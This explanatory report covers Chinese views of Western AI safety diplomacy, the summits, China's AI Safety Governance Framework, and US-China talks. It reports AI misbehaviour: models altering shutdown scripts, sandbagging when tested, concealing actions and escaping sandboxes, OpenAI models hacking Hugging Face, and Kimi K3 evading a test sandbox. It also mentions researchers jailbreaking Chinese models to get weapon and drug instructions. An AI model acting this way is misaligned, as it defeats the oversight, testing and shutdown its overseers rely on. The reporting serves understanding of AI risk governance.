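# Chinese views of Western AI safety diplomacy and the prospects for US-China dialogue

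## What is Western AI safety diplomacy, and who speaks for China about it?

Since 2023 governments and companies, most of them Western, have tried to agree on tests, standards and limits for the most capable AI systems. They work through summits, a network of government institutes that study and test AI models, and increasingly proposals written by the companies. China has joined some of these efforts but not others. Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that such rules would also keep the United States ahead. Yet Chinese leaders warn of some of the dangers these rules are meant to address, and they have reopened official talks with Washington.

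Both attitudes were on display in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. By the 14th the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, had dismissed it in an editorial as a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Ten days after that, China's commerce ministry told reporters that Beijing and Washington had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) recounted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents bearing on national security. ("First" needs a qualification. Officials had last met about AI in May 2024, and the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start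 again, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter analysis from that month.)

Much of the contradiction between these responses can be explained by who was speaking and to which Americans, so neither has to be dismissed as noise. A tabloid was answering the head of a company, while a ministry was dealing with a government whose president had just told the United Nations that he wanted no global rules for AI.

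### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, applies the word "frontier" mainly to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so a rule for frontier models always applies to whoever has the most advanced models at the time, or models close to them.

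Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access to the model. The difference can matter in an emergency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face. Its head, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, and the team turned to an open model from China.

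Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be a shortcut for a developer who is behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, was probably alluding to distillation when he said in New Delhi that US companies "recognize the tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' claimed breakthroughs (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

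Export controls are US legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. They are formally separate from safety, but the same people often argue for both. In his essay, for example, Amodei asked the industry to slow down and also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

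Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. Only Track 1 can commit a government to anything. In Track 2, academics and retired officials can try out ideas that their governments would not yet endorse.

### The summits and the institute network

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failures of control. They committed only to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and writing their own domestic policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". The looseness of these commitments probably helps explain why so many countries agreed to the declaration.

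Six months later, in Seoul, the texts were more specific, and China did not sign them. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The next day 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement agreeing to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model poses a severe risk unless its developer adds safeguards. Their examples were the ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight by deceiving people or replicating autonomously. The United States signed both texts. Chinese officials, academics and companies attended and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but British officials did not say there why China had not signed. Beijing may have objected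 to thresholds, or it may have preferred to do this kind of work at the United Nations, its traditional venue.

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the final statement along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union; the United States and Britain declined. *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reported that a spokesman for the British prime minister said only that London could not agree to all parts of the text. China's signature does not show that it had become more concerned than the United States about frontier models, because most of the text, in the version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), concerns access for poorer countries, energy, jobs and market concentration. The signatories dealt with safety in a short paragraph, mostly by commending the two earlier summits.

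India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Iran. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the American endorsement noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. The text was easy to endorse, since the version that the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety".

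Smaller groups of countries have since asked for more. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, twenty countries urged members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which the companies accepted some independent testing of their models. Neither the US nor China joined either initiative, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

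| Text | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | May 2024 | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No (attended) | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-country statement at the UN | September 2026 | No | No |
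| Paris Call | November 2026 | No | No |

The only two texts with both names on them are among those that asked least of anyone.

The Seoul Statement of Intent also led to a standing body. In November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to cooperate on the science of AI safety (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). China was not a founding member and has not joined since. It is not among the members listed in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025), or in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AI Security Institute's account of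 a 2026 meeting in Seoul. By December 2025 the members had dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's work is technical. Its first guidance document covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, making results comparable across evaluators, and getting a model to show its full capabilities. None of this binds China, but any future agreement that relies on testing would need similar methods, and the network's members are writing them without Chinese participation.

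China has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit and is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and ministry research groups. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test models itself, although several of its members do.

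Companies also take part in this diplomacy. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed separate commitments to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. Only one of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were addressing the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check each other's compliance, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

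### Washington's change of course

Those two men were not speaking for their government. Under President Joe Biden, the United States had signed everything offered at Bletchley and Seoul. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and within weeks his vice president, JD Vance, argued in Paris against Europe's strict approach to regulating technology companies. A year later, in New Delhi, Kratsios summarized US policy by saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, on the same day that the twenty countries called for an institution to oversee it.

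Kratsios argued that a policy focus on "safety and speculative risks" entrenches the companies that are already ahead and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He then offered his audience American chips and models. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organization that China launched in July 2026, shares his concern that safety rules can serve the powerful, but appears to see the United States as the power in question. It warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg read as a criticism of American export controls.

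The Trump administration's rejection of global governance does not extend to every arrangement. The United States stayed in the institute network after the change of name, and it endorsed the New Delhi text. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). That same week, his Treasury Secretary disclosed the proposal for incident notices with China. The administration has refused international supervision but has been readier to deal with Beijing directly.

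A claim about what "the West" wants from China therefore needs to specify who wants it. Canada and its partners want an international institution. Anthropic's chief executive wants frontier AI development to slow down and China to get fewer chips. The White House dislikes the ideas of an institution and a slowdown, but keeps its own export controls.

### How to weigh a Chinese source

"China" also covers speakers with different levels of authority. Xi Jinping's speeches carry the most, followed roughly in order by ministry statements, party and state media, think tanks and university centers, and companies. The more authoritative sources tend to give less detail, so the most specific Chinese proposals usually come from people who cannot commit anyone to them.

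Xi heads both the party and the state, so his words mark out what every official below him can safely repeat. Standing next to Trump on 24 September, he said that the development of AI should be "always under human control". From this one can infer that control over AI is an approved subject and that Chinese negotiators can accept language about it. One cannot infer a test, a deadline or a limit. The phrase was also close to what speakers at the Security Council had used the day before. Speeches are a poor guide to priorities, too, since a leader can endorse safety and growth in the same breath. Singer and colleagues judged in 2025 that Chinese leaders had signaled concern about safety while their immediate priority was innovation for the sake of the economy. (Trump's own summary that morning, that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", is evidence about Trump.)

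Ministry statements show the government's position on a given day, and they are the best Chinese evidence that a meeting took place or an agreement exists. But they can give very little detail. When the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue, the Chinese announcement didn't describe its scope, while Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A reader who relied on Bessent alone might have mistaken what Washington wanted to discuss for a joint agenda.

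State media are the Chinese sources that foreign readers most often misread. The People's Daily is the Communist Party's official newspaper, and the Global Times belongs to the same group but writes in a far more combative style. The two can also differ in content. Just before the May summit the People's Daily described AI safety risks as a challenge that China and the United States share. In September the Global Times saw a plot in Amodei's essay, while the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, kept to a general warning that fearmongering and confrontation harm AI governance, according to Anadolu's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. The Global Times editorial is good evidence that the authorities are content to see this line of argument in print, but it was no help in predicting what the commerce ministry would announce ten days later.

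An article's official weight also depends on its type. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports Trump's speech without comment, although the state news agency's editors chose to end with the UN secretary-general and Brazil's president asking for rules. After the Paris summit, China Daily (2025) cited "analysts" to argue that America's refusal to sign made Xi's own governance initiative more relevant, which is closer to promotion. Signed opinion pieces carry still less official weight. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) attacked a US demand that Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its advanced models; its publication in China Daily suggests little more than that the argument was welcome. The categories also overlap. Ding, who derided Western fears of Chinese AI in the Global Times article *What is behind the rise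 of 'China AI threat' narrative*, is both a senior editor at the People's Daily and a fellow at a university institute.

Chinese media are less uniform than the English-language state press suggests. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes two examples. A Chinese article called Amodei "gentle and elegant" in its coverage of an earlier essay hostile to the Communist Party, and a widely syndicated commentary stressed US Senator Bernie Sanders's worries about extinction and his interest in a treaty.

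Think tanks and universities supply most of the detail on Chinese views. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University dismissed a sweeping US-China framework as unrealistic and suggested narrower steps, including a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later Bessent described something similar. This does not prove that she influenced the US Treasury, but it suggests that expert writing can show in advance which ideas Beijing might tolerate. The experts' access to power varies, and outsiders can seldom measure it. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main conduits for policy ideas in China, and CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. But the association's exact relationship to the government remained unclear after dozens of interviews. Chinese experts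 who travel to safety conferences are also presumably more worried about safety than the average official, so foreigners who meet only these experts will be too optimistic.

Companies come last because they can speak only for their own conduct, and they have products to sell. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI developer DeepSeek, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, but this did not make him a spokesman for either. The Seoul summit is the clearest example of why a company's promise should not be read as a national one. Zhipu AI was among the sixteen companies that signed the safety commitments on 21 May 2024, but the Chinese government did not join the ministerial statement the next day.

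## How do people in China think about the dangers of AI?

Chinese leaders, ministries and companies discuss the dangers of AI with one word, anquan (安全), which covers both safety against accidents and security against enemies. Sometimes the context shows which one a speaker means, and sometimes the speaker means both. English translators have to choose. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the official English text of a speech Xi gave in July, he asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms help make decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety" in the same sentence, where either word fits.

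In September 2026, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a document with the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Most of it covers risks an American reader would expect, such as models that invent facts, models that attackers can hijack, and models that deceive the people testing them. But among the risks "inherent" to AI, next to flawed chips and software back doors, the committee also lists certain countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This is unremarkable in Chinese, because the word anquan means both "safety" and "security", and losing access to chips is a security problem. In English, however, it makes American export controls an AI safety risk. Chinese and American delegations could therefore both promise to reduce "AI safety risks" and mean different things.

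"Controllable" (可控) also has several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. So a controllable model may be one that people can switch off, that stays within the party line, or that runs without American parts.

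"Loss of control" (失控) is closer to what Western researchers worry about, which is an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. The term is better evidence of that worry than "controllable" is, but it is imperfect because TC260 also uses it for a single malfunctioning robot in a warehouse fleet.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi gave the speech on 17 July at the World AI Conference (WAIC), which he had never attended in person before. Arcesati notes that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came in closed Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them.

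His four points covered innovation, anquan, cultural diversity, and global governance, including help for developing countries. The point on anquan used both senses of the word, safety and security. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, and wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, presumably a reference to American restrictions.

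Specialists paid most attention to the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati took it as one sign that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models. She also reported that he had referred explicitly to loss of control, his first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. (In the safety passage of the official English text, the nearest wording is "always under human control".) Even so, she thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. She thought an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

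Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, was more inclined to see a change. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it out of duty, but Xi had now featured it prominently twice within days. She attributed the shift to Chinese models catching up. While they lagged, she argued, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications instead. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

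Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China read Xi's speech as an instruction to regulators, without trying to settle what he believes about alignment. She expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, even though Xi had also recommitted China to open-source AI.

TC260's framework, published two months later, helps resolve part of this disagreement. Its drafters say they were trying to answer the four questions Xi had posed in Shanghai, and their principle on "preventing loss of control" repeats his sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. The framework lists poor alignment, and models that hide their abilities or refuse commands, under inherent risks. It lists escape from human control under secondary risks, alongside AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. So the phrase,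 as Chinese officials use it, does include what Western researchers mean by alignment and loss of control. Arcesati's caution still applies to Xi himself, because outsiders cannot tell how high he would rank these dangers on such a long and mixed list.

On 15 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing took AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously and called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

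### The September 2026 framework

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has issued a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The drafters of the third version included research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

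The passages on loss of control have become less hypothetical with each version. In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

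According to the preface to the 2026 version of the framework, AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency in which models optimize themselves and improve recursively. (Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better one, which then does the same.) The preface adds that whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control "demands attention and vigilance", in the translation given in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. On the day the framework came out, China Daily accused American executives of using talk of a slowdown to protect their lead. Amodei, one of the executives it attacked, had based his case for caution on the same self-accelerating tendency.

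A box in the text on "unexpected autonomous behavior" describes cases from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores, which sounds very much like the OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face. The drafters conclude that such behavior challenges the validity of safety testing. Western alignment researchers make the same argument, and its inclusion suggests that the document is concerned with more than censorship.

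The document is also fairly even-handed about open and closed models. According to the document, outsiders can't audit the safety rules of closed models, while users of open models can strip out the safeguards, and no one can repair every copy at once. The admission about open models is more interesting because Chinese companies rely so heavily on open-weight models.

The framework's principles call promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), with risk prevention as the starting point and aim. For catastrophic risk, the framework includes a promise to study guidelines that everyone could accept. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow.

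The later parts of the Chinese document go well beyond anything in an American safety bill. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, highlights threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and the loss of cultural diversity. The document's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentary oversimplifies a little when it says that Americans fear technology escaping people's control while China fears it escaping the order of state and society, since the Chinese document covers the American fear as well.

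Chinese policy has become most practical on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The framework's appendix on agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel manual, gives each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, requires a person to approve risky actions, and has the operator revoke the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies had already named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. A mandatory national standard is being drafted, and Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, believes it would be the first of its kind in the world. These measures fit a general outlook described in The Standard's *How China is preparing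 for the risk of AI escaping human control*: Chinese policymakers have mostly treated AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

Some of the official alarm is about American models specifically. The day before TC260 published, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He was more worried that an AI's makers or their customers might use it against China than that it might escape its makers' control.

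### Institutions

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, grew out of worries about AI among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. According to Singer and colleagues, the subject became respectable in 2023 because China took part in the Bletchley summit and prominent Chinese researchers signed a statement on extinction risk organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, internationally connected experts in China began designing a body that could talk to those institutes and still fit into Chinese politics.

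A coalition let the government avoid choosing a winner among rival laboratories and let the members keep their independence. The association is centered on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The most unusual member is a center for industrial development under the industry ministry. The center also works with the semiconductor and military industries and has little history in AI policy. Singer and colleagues suspect that it may be there to advocate for development.

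The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, and think the government's main motive was probably to get a seat in international discussions. If so, the association's standing depends on whether it remains the best way to get that seat. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that the new cooperation organization in Shanghai would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

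The member institutions do the testing. They check for outputs that could damage China's image, and some also test for extreme risks much as Western evaluators do, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits the Shanghai AI Laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities. Singer and colleagues add that outsiders cannot always judge the nature and quality of the members' evaluations, so a foreign government could not yet rely very heavily on those evaluations.

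The CAC, rather than these laboratories, decides which models can reach the public. Before legally launching a model in China, a developer must file it (备案) with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. A standard issued in March 2025 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly, and covers 31 main risks, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. The Chinese state can therefore block a model before release, a power the US government has generally lacked, though this doesn't mean the regulator has mainly used that power to reduce the dangers of AI.

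### Chinese scientists

Some Chinese scientists worried about advanced AI long before their government said much about it, and they disagree about what to do. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of the most vocal. They were chosen because they are vocal, so they are not a representative sample of the profession.

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself without limit. He was hopeful, though unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in all areas. They traced the danger to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness", a term they used loosely. In 2023 he signed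 an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later seemed to move away from that position, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. BAAI itself has not produced much safety research, according to the essay.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and has put more resources into it. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, this is more demanding than Huang's view, because a developer whose safety work lagged would have to wait for it to catch up. Zhou also wants researchers to build safe AI from the start rather than make it safe afterward. But SafeWork-R1, the model his laboratory built along these lines, was not obviously trained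 differently from other models.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks the trouble has already begun. Everyone expected to lose control of robots once they were nearly as clever as people, he said in 2022, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He had in mind the unreliability of neural networks, and his examples were biased algorithms and fraud with deepfakes. At that time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. He also sees a tension that Zhou's graph leaves out: a machine that is to become intelligent needs some freedom, and so cannot obey completely. (Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him some reason to stress the need for them.)

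Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, puts more weight on differences between countries. He told a Beijing seminar in July 2026 that rich countries were much better prepared for AI risks than others and that the UN was the right central platform, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*.

These experts are in contact with their foreign colleagues. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on AI safety, lists a steering committee that includes Zhou, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are also members, though everyone takes part as an individual. Tse writes that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ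 over how to frame and rank them. This is probably right for the experts who attend such meetings.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might have to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks" (The Korea Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Some of the risks had already appeared by then. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox in August 2026, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng warned in a co-written paper that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy".

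### How Western warnings reach Chinese readers

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, wanted to know what happens to Western writing about AI risk once it enters China. For a study published in AI Frontiers in May 2026, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four essays. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and all four have a good deal to say about China:

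- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for preserving American dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells the story of a race between the United States and China.
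- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei, goes through the main risks of powerful AI and possible defenses against them.

Chinese interest in the four essays was uneven. Duff found only six Chinese articles on *Superintelligence Strategy* and 13 on *Situational Awareness*. Some of the 13 appeared a year late, prompted by the success of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. The other two essays had more than 20 articles each, and Duff estimated that coverage of each probably reached over a million readers. The best summaries came from technology accounts on the messaging service WeChat. The liveliest arguments were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

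Of the 61 sources, 85% were neutral, by which Duff means that they took no position on what the essay said. He describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement. "Sympathetic" is somewhat stronger than the figure supports, since a writer who summarizes an argument without comment may agree with it, doubt it or just want the traffic. Still, notably few of the sources attacked the essays, considering what the essays say.

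This is partly because many readers never saw those parts. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose plot is about that race, and 18% for Amodei's essay. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". An abridged timeline of *AI 2027* left out everything to do with China. The financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat.

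Duff thinks that writers and editors probably made these cuts without being told to. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some outlets did discuss the awkward passages. He also suspects that readers of technology news care more about technology than about geopolitics. The cuts left Amodei's safety warnings intact but removed much of his hostility to Beijing, which may help explain why Chinese technology media admired him in January and the Global Times denounced him in September.

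The study covers four essays and the outlets that chose to write about them, so it may well miss people who ignored the essays because they thought them foolish. It also measures media coverage, and officials' views can't be inferred from the 85%. The only state-affiliated interest came from a state media outlet that picked up two of the essays and a state-backed think tank that discussed a third. Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI. That was reasonable in May, but by September state media had at least a shared line on American calls for a slowdown. He also argues that these ideas can reach policymakers, because Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers are known to carry foreign debates into the regulatory process. This is plausible, though he did not trace any of the four essays that far. His most useful finding for diplomats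 is that Chinese participants in Track 1 and Track 2 talks who follow technology probably know the Western arguments already.

### Is Beijing sincere?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project has made the most detailed case for doubt, beginning with what AI anquan covers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, which Western researchers took as a sign that the two countries' developers were converging on the same safeguards. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the regulator's March 2025 standard, which puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programs and gave stock statements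 about the government's efforts, while the third named some and then promoted official ones.

His second argument, in a later article for the China Media Project, is about ordinary safety failures. He and his colleagues took about five minutes to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to produce fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it terminated their accounts when they tried the trick there. DeepSeek's own technical papers showed that users could break its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models.

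The Chinese state had shown that it could make companies train their models to avoid certain answers about Taiwan, but it had evidently not pressed them as hard about anthrax. Colville attributes this to the state putting national standing and growth ahead of safety when they conflict, and he expects "China first, not safety first". An official commentary on the 2025 framework does say that the framework would help "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

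Those who disagree mostly accept the facts about censorship. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of the 2025 framework found an "unwavering focus" on content alongside a growing concern with loss of control. A government can want to censor chatbots and also fear losing control of AI, and experience in regulating content may have given regulators some tools for addressing loss of control.

Chinese warnings about AI also don't seem to be a performance for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of its sources are in Chinese, and that many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. It acknowledges that some experts may speak up to look farsighted. The concern also appears in places few foreigners would look, such as a paper by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the party trains its officials. The paper, *从二阶防控到四阶规避*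 (Weng 翁, 2025), asks how to design institutions that would prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Its proposals include safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and built-in redundancy.

Colville's tests date from 2025, before Xi's speech, the rules for agents and the third framework, and Chinese companies have released newer models since. But the speech, rules and framework are only texts, so they don't show whether the behavior he measured has changed. Based on public evidence, the scientists and the people who draft the standards seem sincerely concerned. There is much less evidence that their concern would prevail if it conflicted with growth, and the drafters themselves call innovation the first priority. The mandatory standard for agents could provide better evidence, especially if the regulator used it to hold back a popular Chinese product for nonpolitical reasons.

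## Why do Chinese commentators see Western safety proposals as a way to lock in American advantage?

Chinese commentators ask the question about sincerity in the other direction. When American companies call for tests, standards and a slower pace, many writers in China suspect that they are at least partly trying to keep China behind. In September 2026 these writers had an unusually good occasion to say so. From what they published then, one can put together an argument that runs roughly like this:

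1. Whoever has the most advanced models writes the rules for them.
2. Tests, audits and other compliance costs weigh more on companies that are behind than on the leaders.
3. If everyone slows down together, everyone keeps the place they had when the slowdown began.
4. Meanwhile, limits on chips and distillation stop those who are behind from catching up.
5. So rules adopted for the sake of safety preserve the American lead.

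The conclusion that the rules would preserve America's lead could be true even if everyone who proposed them were honest. Most of the commentators also make the stronger claim that preserving the lead is the rules' purpose, which needs separate evidence.

Chinese articles also tend to conflate two versions of the argument. In the commercial version, large American companies are protecting themselves from competitors, including American start-ups and developers of open models as well as Chinese companies. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry obtains the rules that suit it. Limits on chips hardly matter in this version. In the geopolitical version, the United States is containing China, mainly through those limits. A policy can serve one of these purposes without serving the other. An expensive audit that only American law required might protect Anthropic from a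 start-up in California, but it would help DeepSeek. Export controls hurt DeepSeek but don't protect Anthropic from OpenAI.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, suggested one connection between the two versions. Stan reported his argument that once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. Presumably he meant that the company's interests then become hard to tell apart from the country's, including for the company's own executives.

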